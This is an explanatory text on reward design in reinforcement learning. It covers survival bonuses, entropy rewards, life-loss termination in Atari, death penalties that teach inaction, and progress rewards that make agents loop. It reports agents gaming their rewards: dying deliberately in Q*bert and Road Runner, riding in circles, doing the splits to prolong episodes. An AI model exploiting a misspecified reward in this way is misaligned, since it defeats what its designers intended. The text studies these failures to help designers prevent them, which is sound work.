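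Curiosity rewards have the same property. Burda and colleagues rewarded their agents when a network predicted the next observation badly. This prediction error is never negative, so an agent that treats death as terminal has a reason to stay alive that is unrelated to curiosity. To avoid this, they let the value estimates continue across the end of each game, so that death was an ordinary step that returned the player to the start. The agents still learned to avoid dying, because they had seen the start many times and could predict it well.

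Researchers have studied the effect most closely in adversarial imitation learning, which trains an agent from demonstrations instead of a score. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a given step came from the expert and not from the agent. Programmers commonly set the agent's reward to either −log(1 − D), which is never negative, or log D, which is never positive. Both rise with D, but because rewards after an episode ends count as zero, the first formula works as a survival bonus and the second as a time penalty.

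*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) uses a three-state example to show how the first formula can make an agent worse at imitation. The expert goes from the start to a middle state and then to the goal. The agent can also return from the middle state to the start and repeat the first move before finishing.

Suppose the discriminator has trained against an agent that goes back once. The first move makes up half of the expert's steps and half of the agent's, so its D is 1/2. The final move makes up half of the expert's steps but only a quarter of the agent's, so its D is 2/3. The move back never appears in the demonstrations and earns almost nothing. The first move therefore earns about 63 per cent as much as the final one. At a γ of 0.99, the direct route would beat the detour only if the first move earned less than about 2 per cent as much as the final one,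 so the agent earns more by going back than by copying the expert.

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* gives a more general version, in which a perfect discriminator gives a reward of R for each expert move and 0 for any other. An agent one step from the goal can finish and receive R once, or it can step away for 0, step back for R, and repeat this forever. Looping has a discounted return of γR/(1 − γ²), which is more than R whenever γ exceeds about 0.618. At the usual γ of 0.99, the return is nearly 50 times as large as from finishing.

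The paper also tested agents without the discriminator, giving them the same reward on every step so that they learned nothing from the demonstrations. The researchers trained agents on five small grid games with three random seeds each, and recorded 20 test runs per seed. The table gives the percentage of runs that completed the task. In the first two games, an episode can end only at the goal or at the time limit, while the other three also have wrong endings.

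| Reward on each step | Empty room | Key and door | Four doors | Two doors in order | Lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, always positive | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant, +0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learned, always negative | 100 | 100 | 93 | 83 | 85 |
| Constant, −0.69 | 100 | 25 | 38 | 0 | 65 |
| Learned, either sign | 100 | 100 | 97 | 91 | 97 |

In the empty room, an agent with a constant penalty and no information about the expert did as well as one that had learned from 1,000 demonstrations. Anyone who tested an imitation method only on that game could mistake the effect of the penalty for successful imitation. In the game with four doors, opening any door ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success. The same agent went to the nearest door and completed the task in 38 per cent of the test runs, not much more than the 25 per cent expected by chance. It never succeeded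 in the game with two doors, where the task is to open the red door before the blue one and opening the blue door ends the episode.

The sign can differ even between implementations of the same algorithm. *DERAIL* compared three implementations of one adversarial method on its three-state game, with 15 training runs each. Two matched the expert when every step earned +1, which made staying right, but did worse than random play when every step earned −1, which made leaving right. The third succeeded only when leaving was right.

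Using log D − log(1 − D), the reward in the last row of the table, which can have either sign, is a simple remedy that works on only some tasks. Wang and Li (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, tried eight formulas on six continuous control tasks, with five training runs for each. The always-positive logarithm scored between 91 and 110 per cent of the expert's return on all six. The formula that can have either sign and the always-negative one both scored about 1 per cent or less on Ant, Hopper and Walker2d. On HalfCheetah, where a fall doesn't end the episode, all three scored about 110 per cent.

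Kostrikov and colleagues had already described a mechanism that would explain these failures. Early in training, the discriminator easily tells a clumsy agent from an expert, so even a formula that is balanced in principle, with both positive and negative rewards, gives mostly negative ones. The agent then learns to fall quickly, before it can learn to walk. The grid games are short, and their agents may have begun to move like experts soon enough to avoid this.

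Wang and Li also found that a positive reward can be too large. One of their formulas, e raised to the power D, is never below 1, even for steps that look nothing like the expert's. Agents trained with it scored 56 per cent on Hopper, 24 per cent on Walker2d and about zero on Ant, while agents rewarded with D itself, which runs from 0 to 1, matched the expert on all three. They suspect that the guaranteed reward spoils early learning. The walker with a bonus of 5 also received most of its reward whatever it did.

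### Bonuses for acting at random

Entropy bonuses are another hidden source of survival reward. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm for continuous movements, keeps the agent exploring by rewarding entropy, a measure of how random its choices are. The agent receives this reward only while the episode lasts.

Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, showed that an entropy reward, given for acting randomly, can turn a time penalty into a survival bonus. Their agent starts at one end of a chain of five positions, loses 0.05 per step, and can end the episode only by reaching the other end. With a common entropy weight of 0.2, an agent acting randomly receives about 0.14 per step for its randomness, so it gains about 0.09 per step overall. Agents trained with this fixed weight hardly ever learned to finish. When the algorithm adjusted the weight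 automatically, as it usually does, agents did learn, but more slowly.

Bad behaviour can persist after the per-step reward that encouraged it has almost vanished. On a two-legged walking task, one agent learned to do the splits, sitting on the ground with its legs apart. This didn't count as a fall, so the episode ran to its limit of 1,600 steps. The behaviour began after about a million training steps, when the per-step entropy reward was still substantial. By two million steps the reward had become very small, but the agent was still doing the splits.

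Yu and colleagues propose two remedies. One subtracts the running average of the entropy reward, so that it is about zero on a typical step. The other removes entropy from the value estimates and uses it only to update the policy. Both worked on the chain and the ordinary walking task, and the second did better on a version of the walking task with obstacles. When they changed the chain so that it never ended, all methods did equally well. On four standard MuJoCo locomotion tasks the differences were small, even though three of those tasks end when the robot falls. The hidden bonus was probably too small beside the ordinary rewards to matter, or encouraged the right behavior.

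### Changing what an ending is worth

In all these cases, the constant does harm because the agent compares it with the value of a terminal state, which is zero. A designer can therefore change that value instead of adjusting the constant.

Kostrikov and colleagues do this for imitation learning. They treat the time after an episode as a state that the agent enters and never leaves, and the discriminator learns a reward for being there. Ending the episode becomes attractive if the expert's episodes end at the goal, but if a fall ends the episode and the expert never falls, the discriminator treats that state as unlike the expert's behaviour. The method's weakness is that all endings share one state. In the grid games above, a version of it completed the task in every run in the empty room but in only 26 per cent of runs with four doors, where it had trouble distinguishing the right door from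 the wrong ones.

Kobayashi (2023), in *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State*, proposes a repair for ordinary rewards. It rests on the observation that the two possible errors are not equally bad. If rewards are mostly positive, a value of zero makes endings look too poor, and the agent keeps exploring for longer than it needs to. If rewards are mostly negative, zero makes endings look too good, and the agent may learn to fail on purpose. So Kobayashi always errs on the low side. When an episode ends in state s′, the learning target is not the reward r alone but

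r + γV(s′) − U

Here V(s′) is the network's estimate of what the state would be worth if the episode continued, and U is a non-negative deduction. With a γ of 0.99 and the setting used in the experiments, U is about one eighth of |V(s′) − V(s)| + |r/(1 − γ) − V(s)|. Both differences are close to zero when the situation has settled, such as when a robot arm rests at its target, so U is then small.

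Kobayashi tested this on a task in which a cart balances two linked poles, after subtracting 10 from every reward so that all were negative. In the MuJoCo version, the two algorithms tested scored about 36 points each with the usual value of zero, and about 6,000 and 8,100 with the repair, averaged over 12 training runs. The low scores are partly a learning failure, but the subtraction also made dropping the poles earn more total reward than balancing them, although Kobayashi describes it as leaving the optimal policy unchanged.

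The problem also appeared on a physical robot, a chain of five motorised joints hanging from a bar. Its task was to swing as far as possible with all its joints moving together. The reward was always negative, and an episode ended in failure if a motor drew more than 1 ampere. Each method had three training runs. With a terminal value of zero, the robot learned to overload its motors as fast as possible. When the method treated the cut-off as if the episode had continued, the robot kept overloading its motors because the reward did not penalise this. Only training with the repair taught the robot to swing its joints together while keeping the current down.

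The repair has a drawback when episodes end in success, because it lowers the value of success too. In an arm-reaching task whose rewards were already negative, one of the two algorithms did worse with the repair (−11.4) than with the usual zero (−8.6). The size of the deduction is also set by a rule of thumb, and Kobayashi suggests treating different kinds of ending differently. When the designer can tell success from failure, it is more direct to set a suitable reward for each. The next section covers explicit penalties for failure.

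### Why designers still use the bonus

Despite these problems, survival bonuses remain standard in robot training. *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives survival a weight of 1 and the tracking rewards a total weight of 4.5. *Ada-BFM* (2026) adopts the same survival term and withholds it when an episode ends for any reason other than the time limit. *HLO-AMP* (2026), which trains humanoids to move objects, gives a reward of 5 per step for staying alive and a weight of 10 to the task.

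*HuMBLE* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the Atlas and Unitree G1 humanoids, uses an even larger bonus. It gives survival a weight of 30, compared with 5 each for matching the commanded speed and turning rate. A robot that stood still whatever the command would therefore get at least three quarters of the maximum from these three terms. The robots nevertheless walked, turned and sidestepped on command, indoors and outdoors.

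The training procedure probably explains why such a bonus did not make the robots stand still. They first learned to copy recorded human movements, while simulated forces helped support them, and only then practised following commands. By the time standing still became an option, they could already walk without falling, so p in the rough calculation above was close to zero and walking did not reduce the bonus they received.

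Zhang and colleagues use the bonus to discourage early endings and to keep the total reward positive. The second purpose matters because their imitation reward subtracts the square of each tracking error, with no lower limit. Without the bonus, a robot that copied the movement badly would have a negative reward on most steps and would score highest by falling over at once. When a reward consists largely of penalties, the penalties favor quitting early, and the survival bonus corrects that bias. HuMBLE shows that a robot can walk well with a large bonus, but not that 30 is better than a smaller bonus that would also keep the total positive.

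A designer can also attach a condition to the bonus. *Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots* (2026) trained an agent to steer through a maze, with a penalty of 0.5 for touching a wall. An agent can avoid that penalty by standing still, so the researchers added a bonus of 0.02 per step, given only while the agent moves forward faster than 5 centimetres per second. The reward for reaching the goal is 100. At a γ of 0.99, the bonus would have to exceed about 1 per step, or 50 times the chosen bonus, before endless wandering became better than finishing.

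## What happens when an agent is punished for losing a life?

Many Atari games give the player several lives and end when the last one is lost. Losing a life usually doesn't lower the score, so an agent that learns only from the score gets no immediate signal that anything went wrong. Designers often add such a signal, and the best-known method comes from the 2015 version of DQN, which treated each lost life as the end of an episode during training but played whole games when tested.

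### Three ways to make a lost life count

Under life-loss termination, the training program ends the episode when the player loses a life. In DQN, the game continues and a new episode begins with the player's next life. A program can instead restart the whole game, so the agent only practises the first life of each game.

When the agent loses a life, a program can instead mark the state as terminal for the learning algorithm but let the episode continue. *Beyond The Rainbow* (Clark, Towers and colleagues, 2025) calls this "life information" and distinguishes it from ending the episode, because the agent goes on to experience later parts of the game.

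An explicit death penalty subtracts an amount P from the reward when the player dies. Later rewards still count, unless the episode also ends there.

| Method | DQN's learning target for the fatal step | What the agent plays next |
|---|---|---|
| No signal until the game is over | r + γ max Q(s′, a′) | Its next life |
| Life-loss termination | r | A new episode, from the next life or from the start of the game |
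| Terminal signal without a reset | r | Its next life, in the same episode |
| Death penalty | r − P + γ max Q(s′, a′) | Its next life |

Here s′ is the state where the next life begins. Life-loss termination and the terminal signal give DQN the same target, so they differ only in the experience the agent collects.

Suppose the corridor game gives the player three lives. Falling into the pit costs one life and puts the player back in cell 0, and only the third fall ends the game. With no signal for a lost life, the first fall is worth 0.99 × 9.14 = 9.04, the same as waiting for one step and only 0.09 less than moving right. If the algorithm treats the first fall as terminal, the fall is worth 0 and the difference grows to 9.14.

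Roderick and colleagues show something similar in Breakout, where the values of different actions are often close together. The values are much further apart when the player must move left immediately or drop the ball, which the algorithm treats as the end of an episode.

### When a value of zero is not a punishment

Treating a lost life as terminal removes the term γ max Q(s′, a′) from the Q-learning target. The penalty therefore equals the discounted future reward the agent predicts it would earn after losing the life. An untrained agent predicts no future reward, so it receives no penalty. The penalty grows as the agent learns to score, without the designer having to set its size.

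If the agent expects to lose points after dying, the rule makes dying more attractive. Suppose every step in the three-life corridor carries a penalty of 1.2. Walking straight to the flag is worth −2.34. With no signal for a lost life, falling once and then walking is worth −3.52, and falling three times is worth −3.56, so the best player walks. With the rule, a single fall is worth −1.2, so the best player jumps into the pit.

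Roderick and colleagues point out that almost all Atari games give positive rewards. Their exception is Pong, where the agent loses a point whenever the opponent scores. The rule is therefore fairly safe on Atari, but a designer who adds penalties to a game's score can't rely on it.

### How discounting hides the cost of a life

Even without a penalty for losing a life, an agent that loses one gives up future reward, because the game ends sooner. But the end of the game may be too far away for the agent to take it into account. DQN chooses an action every four frames, or about 15 times a second. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward half a minute away is discounted to about 1 per cent of its value.

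In an invented game with three lives, an agent scores a point every ten steps on average and each life lasts 500 steps. If the agent dies at the very start of its first life, it loses a third of its final score.

| How the loss is counted | Cost of dying at once |
|---|---|
| Points in the final score | 50 |
| Discounted return, with no signal for a lost life | 0.0004 |
| Discounted return, with a lost life as terminal | 9.9 |

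Without a life-loss signal, losing a life barely changes the agent's estimate of future reward, because the 500 lost steps come off the end of the game. The rule makes the agent count the rest of its current life as the loss instead, which is what it actually loses.

Life-loss termination also encourages the right behavior in this game. The final score is the sum of the points from each life, and nothing that happens in one life affects another, so a player who does as well as possible in each life gets the best total. The rule treats every life as a separate game, and it works well to the extent that lives are independent.

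A higher discount factor has part of the same effect. With a γ of 0.997, which Clark and colleagues use, dying immediately in the invented game lowers the return by about 1.3 even with no life-loss signal. Their reason for raising γ was more general. A low value can make an agent prefer a policy that doesn't collect the most points.

### What the experiments found

The clearest evidence for the rule comes from Roderick and colleagues, who trained DQN with and without it on Breakout and Seaquest for 50 million steps, testing every 250,000. In Breakout, the agent with the rule improved much faster. The other agent reached similar scores about halfway through training, but its results varied much more. In Seaquest, which has longer episodes and more moving objects, the agent with the rule did better throughout. Roderick and colleagues conclude that the rule is essential for matching the original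 DQN results.

*Dopamine* (Castro, Moitra and colleagues, 2018), a paper on Google's research library of the same name, repeated the comparison with newer agents and averaged five runs for each setting. The rule improved scores in some of the simpler games, sometimes dramatically, but it helped DQN less than the more advanced agents. This fits poorly with the idea that only weak learners need the rule, though the comparison covers few games.

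Castro and colleagues also warn that the rule does harm in other games, and so does *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017). Both papers take the warning from an appendix to *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016), which describes the observation as anecdotal and gives figures for only one game, Montezuma's Revenge. The agent in that paper received an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar screens. The table shows its average score after 200 million frames, with and without random repetition of the previous action.

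| Controls | Lost life as terminal | Only game over as terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Sometimes repeat the previous action | 142.50 | 1,127.05 |
| Always obey the agent | 273.70 | 273.70 |

With unreliable controls, the agent scored almost eight times as much without the rule. But the two scores with reliable controls are identical to two decimal places. Separate experiments are very unlikely to match that closely, so one score is probably a copying error. The paper's main results table also lists 142.50 as the score with unreliable controls, although according to the text those experiments did not use the rule. The harm is plausible, since Bellemare and colleagues note that losing a life in this game is very different from starting again. Still, later papers repeat the warning as a general finding when it rests on one reliable-looking comparison in one game.

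Machado and colleagues recommend ending episodes only when the game is over. They accept that this often makes it hard for an agent to learn the significance of a lost life, but they doubt that ending them at each lost life is useful overall. They also want agents to learn with as little information about each game as possible, including the number of lives. Roderick and colleagues had to modify their connection to the Atari software to obtain the number of lives, and they note that many real-world tasks and open-ended games have no equivalent signal.

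The objection about game-specific information matters most when researchers compare algorithms. A designer who wants an agent to play one game well has less reason to withhold a useful signal.

### The SABER re-test of Rainbow

*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) turned the recommendations into a stricter test called SABER, which forbids the use of life information in training and testing. The agent must choose from all 18 joystick actions, including those that do nothing in a particular game, and on each frame there is a 25 per cent chance that the previous action repeats. A game can last up to 100 hours, but it ends after five minutes without a reward. Researchers report the average score over 100 consecutive training episodes after 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames. SABER scales these scores so that 0 per cent is random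 play and 100 per cent is the human world record, which is available for 58 games.

The re-test used Rainbow, an agent that combines six improvements to DQN. Games in the main comparison were limited to 30 minutes to stay close to the original experiment.

| Rainbow's performance | Original results | Re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Median, as a share of the human record | 4.20% | 2.61% |
| Mean, as a share of the human record | 24.10% | 17.09% |
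| Games above the human record | 2 | 1 |

The median fell by 1.59 percentage points, nearly as much as the 1.8-point gap between DQN and Rainbow when both train under the same conditions. The fall was probably not due to chance, since the median varied by only about 0.2 points between runs on a set of 14 games with five runs each.

The re-test can't show how much of the fall came from removing life information. The original agent had reliable controls and only the useful actions for each game, and its developers reported the score of its best policy instead of its average score during training. Any of these differences could have lowered the median.

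Removing the life signal can also cause a practical problem. In many games, the player must press a particular button to continue after dying. Toromanoff and colleagues found that agents can get stuck for a long time because they don't press it, which fills their stored experience with useless steps. They argue that the problem is worse when losing a life doesn't end the episode, and probably worse still when the agent can choose from all 18 actions.

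Clark and colleagues isolated the life signal more directly by training their agent, which adds six further improvements to Rainbow, with and without a terminal signal for lost lives on a small set of Atari games. They ran the version with the signal three times. They present the results only as a graph, and conclude that scores with life information cannot validly be compared with scores without it.

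Their main results also suggest that a strong agent doesn't need the signal, since their agent trained without life information and still equalled or beat the human baseline in 52 of 60 Atari games. Roderick and colleagues' conclusion that the rule is essential therefore applies to the original DQN, not to deep reinforcement learning in general.

### Which setting an experiment uses

Anyone comparing published Atari scores has to check whether the agents trained with life-loss termination, because both settings are common. The published versions of DQN, C51, Rainbow and IQN all used it in training, but most of the software defaults documented in these papers leave it off. According to Bellemare and colleagues, by 2016 the Arcade Learning Environment, the software that runs the games, gave no terminal signal for a lost life by default. Dopamine's 2018 release also left the rule off by default,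 with a `terminal_on_life_loss` option to turn it on.

However, Dopamine includes separate settings files for reproducing the published agents, so two people can use the same library and algorithm but train on different problems. Castro and colleagues found that switching from the published settings to the defaults changed which of four agents performed best in Seaquest, although those settings also differ in several other ways.

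### What the agent can't learn about dying

Life-loss termination teaches a poor policy when what happens in one life affects the next. Suppose a key lies in the corridor's pit. A player who falls in loses one of three lives but returns to cell 0 with the key, which raises the flag's reward from 10 to 100. The best plan is to jump in at once and then walk to the flag, for a return of 100 × 0.99¹⁰ = 90.4. Walking without the key is worth only 9.14. But an agent trained with life-loss termination learns that the jump is worth 0, however often it observes what follows, so it never learns to fetch the key.

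More training cannot correct this. The agent may play the next life in full and estimate its value accurately, but the algorithm ignores that value when it evaluates the action that led to the death. The rule therefore treats a death that wastes a whole level the same as one that sets the agent back by a second.

This may be what went wrong in Montezuma's Revenge. The player explores a maze of dangerous rooms and, after losing a life, continues from the same part of the maze. A risky jump that reveals how to reach the next room can be well worth losing a life. For an agent with an exploration bonus, the rule also removes any bonuses the agent would collect after dying.

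A further problem, described by Roderick and colleagues, is that an episode's starting point comes to depend on how well the agent played before. In Breakout, an agent that breaks many bricks in one life starts the next with fewer bricks on the screen. The mix of starting positions therefore shifts as the agent improves, so its average score per episode can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to its skill. Strictly, the game is still Markovian, meaning that the present state determines the chances of what follows, although Roderick and colleagues describe the process as no longer so.

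Restarting the whole game after each lost life avoids the shifting start, but the agent then trains only on what it can reach in one life. In the test, it continues with its second and third lives from positions it may never have practised.

### Games in which dying earns points

Roderick and colleagues consider the extra information reasonable because they find it hard to imagine a game in which losing a life is the best policy. Agents have found such situations in two Atari games.

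In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes while enemies give chase. The agent in *Back to Basics* (2018) learned through an evolution strategy, a method that makes random changes to a network and favours the changes that earn higher scores. It learned to wait until an enemy was beside it and then jump off the platform. The enemy followed and died. The agent lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for an extra life, so the agent could keep repeating the trick.

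This is a good policy for maximizing the score, since each cycle gains points and costs no lives overall. An agent trained with life-loss termination would have trouble learning it, because the algorithm stops counting rewards when the player dies. The enemy dies only after following the player down, so the points could easily arrive too late to count. The extra life would have no value to the agent even if the points arrived in time.

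In Road Runner, the player runs from a coyote, eats birdseed for points and moves on to a harder level. *Trial without Error* (2017) describes agents that learn to die at a precise moment near the end of Level 1 so that they repeat part of it. They earn more there than on Level 2, which takes a long time to master, but an agent that had learned to play Level 2 well would not benefit from dying. The paper calls this strategy a local optimum that would never trap a human player.

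Life-loss termination should remove this incentive, because an agent gets no credit for the points it earns when it repeats the level. The rule would therefore block a profitable trick in Q\*bert and correct a mistake in Road Runner. Roderick and colleagues' remark reasonably describes what human players want but is wrong about the score.

*Trial without Error* tried to prevent deaths on Level 1 instead of punishing them. A person watched the agent and blocked dangerous actions, and a neural network then learned to do the same. But an agent exploring at random can find ways of dying that look unlike the network's training examples, and the network fails to block them. Imperfect blocking leaves the incentive to die in place, so the agent keeps learning new versions of the same trick.

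### How a penalty can teach an agent to do nothing

An explicit death penalty avoids some of these problems. Later rewards still count, so the agent can learn that some deaths are worth the penalty. In the corridor with the key, a penalty of 5 for each fall would lower the value of jumping from 90.4 to 85.4, which is still far better than walking without the key.

But the designer has to choose the size of the penalty, and an amount that suits a skilled agent may be far too large for a beginner. Suppose that an agent can attempt something that earns R if it succeeds and costs P if it fails, or can do nothing and earn 0. If it succeeds with probability q, attempting is worthwhile only when

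q > P / (P + R)

If the penalty for losing a life equals the reward for success, an agent must succeed more than half the time for an attempt to be better than doing nothing. If the penalty is ten times the reward, it must succeed about 91 per cent of the time. An agent early in training that succeeds once in ten attempts is better off doing nothing unless the penalty is below one ninth of the reward. An agent that does nothing gets no practice, so it may never become good enough to make the attempt worthwhile.

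In the original corridor game with one life, a penalty for falling into the pit doesn't affect the best player. But for a player who steps left or right at random, any penalty above about 0.73 makes moving worse than standing still. With a penalty of 1, moving at random is worth −0.23, while standing still forever is worth 0.

How much a life-loss penalty affects an agent depends on its learning algorithm. PPO judges an action by how well the agent's current policy does afterwards, so a PPO agent can quickly learn to stand still. Tabular Q-learning is less vulnerable because its targets assume that the agent will choose the best action next. Q-learning with a neural network can be more vulnerable than the tabular version, since a few bad falls may lower its value estimates for many similar positions.

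Life-loss termination can't cause this problem when all the rewards are zero or positive. An attempt then earns at least 0, the same as doing nothing, so any chance of success makes trying better than doing nothing.

### Tennis and Pitfall

Two Atari games have penalties of this kind built in. In Tennis the agent loses a point when its opponent wins one, and in Pitfall it loses points by running into certain hazards. Machado and colleagues explain that random play in these games is more likely to bring negative rewards than positive ones, so many simpler agents learn to stay put. Toromanoff and colleagues give the example of a Tennis agent that doesn't serve. The Arcade Learning Environment limits playing time partly because such a game might otherwise never end, but they argue that the limit doesn't stop agents from learning to do nothing.

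Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues show the pattern clearly in *Increasing the Action Gap* (2016). They trained DQN and two variants of it for 200 million frames with life-loss termination. The best score of all three agents was 0.00 in both games. The variants had done better than DQN on most other games, so a generally stronger learning rule wasn't enough to score above zero.

Life-loss termination could not have helped in Pitfall. An agent that expects no points from staying alive has no reason to avoid dying, and one that expects to lose points would do better by dying.

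Encouraging an agent to explore can lower its score before raising it. Bellemare and colleagues trained an agent with and without an exploration bonus, a reward for unfamiliar screens. With unreliable controls, the scores after 200 million frames were as follows.

| Game | Without exploration bonus | With exploration bonus | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | −12.44 | −20.49 | 0 |
| Pitfall | −8.83 | −155.97 | 0 |

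The bonus kept the agent active, but the agent didn't find enough positive rewards to make up for the points it lost. According to Machado and colleagues, the only agents that had succeeded in Pitfall by 2017 had learned from some form of demonstration. Agent57 later beat the human baseline in both games.

### Penalties in games with frequent rewards

A penalty for dying is less likely to cause inaction if the agent can easily earn positive rewards. Clark and colleagues reject the use of life information in Atari comparisons, but they used explicit penalties when they trained agents on three Nintendo Wii games.

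| Game | Penalty for failing | Frequent positive reward |
|---|---|---|
| Super Mario Galaxy | −1 for each lost life | For progress through the level, and +1 for each life gained |
| Mario Kart Wii | −10 and the end of the episode for driving too slowly for more than 80 frames | +1 for each of 100 checkpoints per lap |
| Mortal Kombat | −10 and the end of the episode for losing all health | +1 for taking a tenth of an opponent's health |

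The agents learned to complete the final level of Super Mario Galaxy, win races on a difficult Mario Kart track and defeat all 15 opponents in Mortal Kombat's endurance mode. The Mario Kart agent could not avoid punishment by doing nothing, because it lost 0.01 on every frame below 65 kilometres per hour and then received the full penalty. In Super Mario Galaxy and Mario Kart, episodes also started from many different points, so the agents could find rewards without surviving everything that came before.

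The penalties may still have made one agent cautious. The Mortal Kombat agent, which was also penalized 1 point for each tenth of its health it lost, quickly learned to dodge and relied heavily on dodging. But dodging makes sense in a mode where the fighter recovers health only after every third opponent, so an agent without the penalties might have learned it too. Clark and colleagues did not train one for comparison.

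## Why do rewards for progress make some agents go in circles?

With a progress reward, an agent in a long corridor earns a little for every step towards the flag, so it can start learning before it happens to reach the flag by chance. But if the agent can undo its progress without a penalty, it can earn the same reward again, and repeating one stretch of the route may earn more than finishing it.

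### Four ways to measure progress

The simplest measure of progress is the distance moved in a chosen direction. Nichol, Pfau and colleagues (2018) used it in *Gotta Learn Fast* for 58 levels from three Sonic the Hedgehog games, in which the player mostly runs to the right. On a winding route, the designer can measure distance along the route instead. ROAR's *Reward Function*, a documentation page for training simulated vehicles, describes finding the point nearest the car on a path of waypoints and rewarding the car as that point advances. This measure could fail where two stretches of road run side by side, because the nearest point might jump from one to the other.

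Another measure is the distance left to the goal. A reward based on the distance itself works like a survival bonus or a time penalty that varies with position, so it is safer to reward each reduction in the distance. If the corridor game gave a reward equal to the player's cell number on every step, waiting forever in cell 9 would be worth 900. If the game instead subtracted the number of cells left after every step, walking to the flag would be worth −34.7, while jumping into the pit would be worth −11 at worst.

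Designers can also reward the agent for passing each of a series of markers along the route, such as checkpoints on a race track. Or they can reward it only when it beats its best position so far in the episode. Nichol and colleagues trained their Sonic agents this way, for reasons the corridor game illustrates.

### The loop in the corridor

Suppose the corridor game gives +1 for each move right and nothing for a move left, on top of the 10 for reaching the flag. A player who walks straight to the flag earns ten progress rewards, worth 9.56 after discounting, and the flag, worth 9.14, for a total of 18.7. A player who steps right and left forever earns 1 on every second step:

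1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²) ≈ 50.3

The loop's return is nearly three times that of winning. The best player gets a slightly higher return, 54.1, by first walking to cell 9, earning a reward on every step, and then moving back and forth beside the flag.

The reward for moving right doesn't have to be as large as 1 to cause this. Call it p, and let R be the flag's reward. A player in cell 9 can finish now for p + R, or step left for nothing and then earn p on every second step. Looping is better when

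γp/(1 − γ²) > p + R

With a γ of 0.99 and a flag worth 10, this happens when p is above about 0.205. A progress reward of roughly 2 per cent of the flag's value is therefore enough to stop an optimal player from finishing.

A time penalty may not help either. Klassen gives an example without discounting in which a cyclist loses 1 point on every move, gains 3 for each move in the right direction and gets 100 at the goal. A move forward earns a net 2 points and a move back loses 1, so each round trip gains 1 point, and enough round trips earn more than any reward for reaching the goal.

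### Three repairs compared

The most obvious fix is to penalize moving backwards. If each move left has a penalty of 1, the endless loop is worth only 0.5, and the best player walks straight to the flag. The penalty could be somewhat smaller than the progress reward, since the flag is an incentive too. In this game, any penalty above about 0.77 makes finishing better than looping.

Another fix is to give the player a reward of 1 only when it enters a cell beyond all those it has already visited in that episode. The endless loop is then worth exactly 1, because only its first step reaches a new furthest cell. The progress rewards over a whole episode can't add up to more than 10 before discounting.

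But this reward depends on the player's history. From cell 3, the expected return from walking to the flag is 16.2 if the player has never been further, but only 12.3 if the player has already been to cell 7, because the next four moves then earn nothing. An agent that sees only its position can't tell these situations apart and has to learn some average of the two values. Adding the furthest cell reached to the agent's observations removes the ambiguity.

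A third fix is to use the potential-based term from the second section, with the cell number as the potential. Its rewards cancel out over a loop by design, so looping earns the agent nothing. In Klassen's example, a potential that rises by 3 with each position before the goal turns the round trip from a gain of 1 into a loss of 2.

The table compares the original reward with the three repairs. The last column is for a player who walks to cell 5, steps back to cell 4 and then continues to the flag.

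| Progress reward | Walk straight to the flag | Step right and left forever | Walk to the flag with one step back |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 right, nothing left | 18.7 | 50.3 | 19.4 |
| +1 right, −1 left | 18.7 | 0.5 | 18.4 |
| +1 for a new furthest cell | 18.7 | 1.0 | 18.4 |
| Potential equal to the cell number | 9.14 | 0 | 8.95 |

Under the original reward, even a single step back raises the return, so an agent that reaches the flag still gains by moving back and forth on the way.

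All three repairs work in the corridor, where moving backwards never helps. They differ when the route to the goal leads away from it for a while. Penalizing backward moves then penalizes a necessary detour, while the new-best reward gives nothing until the player passes its previous best position. The potential-based term also gives negative rewards during the detour, but later rewards fully offset them, so a detour that was worth making without the shaping is still worth making.

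### The bicycle

The best-known case of circling is a simulated bicycle. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) taught an agent to balance and then to ride to a goal 1,000 metres away, with one neural network for balancing and another for steering. In a passage that Klassen quotes, they say that their first experiments rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. This is the corridor loop in two dimensions, since the agent is rewarded during half of each circle and is not punished during the other half. Circles are also stable for a bicycle, so the agent could keep circling without falling.

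The reward function in the published paper does charge for riding away, but not much. Bellemare and colleagues reproduce it in the supplement to *Increasing the Action Gap*. The agent gets −1 for a fall, 0.01 for reaching the goal and, on every other step,

(4 − ψ²) × 0.00004

where ψ is the angle in radians between the bicycle's heading and the direction of the goal. Riding straight at the goal earns 0.00016 per step. The reward stays positive until the bicycle is 2 radians, or about 115 degrees, off course, so a rider who is moving slightly away from the goal still gains. Only the remaining third or so of the possible headings costs anything.

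Over a full circle far from the goal, the average of ψ² is π²/3, or about 3.29, so the average reward is small but positive, at about 0.000028 per step. If only the positive rewards were kept, as the description of the first experiments suggests, the average would more than double, to about 0.000068.

| Riding behaviour | Average reward per step |
|---|---|
| Straight at the goal | 0.00016 |
| Full circles, with the published function | 0.000028 |
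| Full circles, with the penalties removed | 0.000068 |

Riding straight earns more reward per step than circling in both versions, so the reward favours an agent that can hold a course. But reaching the goal ends the ride, while an agent that circles can keep collecting reward. After about 350 steps of circling, the published function has given the agent as much reward as reaching the goal would. An agent that can balance in a turn but can't yet steer also gets a steady reward from circling, and has little reason to risk a fall, which carries a penalty of 1.

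Bellemare and colleagues note that Randløv and Alstrøm considered the function unsuitable for value iteration, which repeatedly applies the Bellman equation to every state, because it rewards riding away from the goal. They replaced it with (π²/4 − ψ² − 1) × 0.001 and raised the reward for reaching the goal to 1. The new function is negative beyond about 69 degrees off course, and riding in a full circle now earns an average of about −0.0018 per step.

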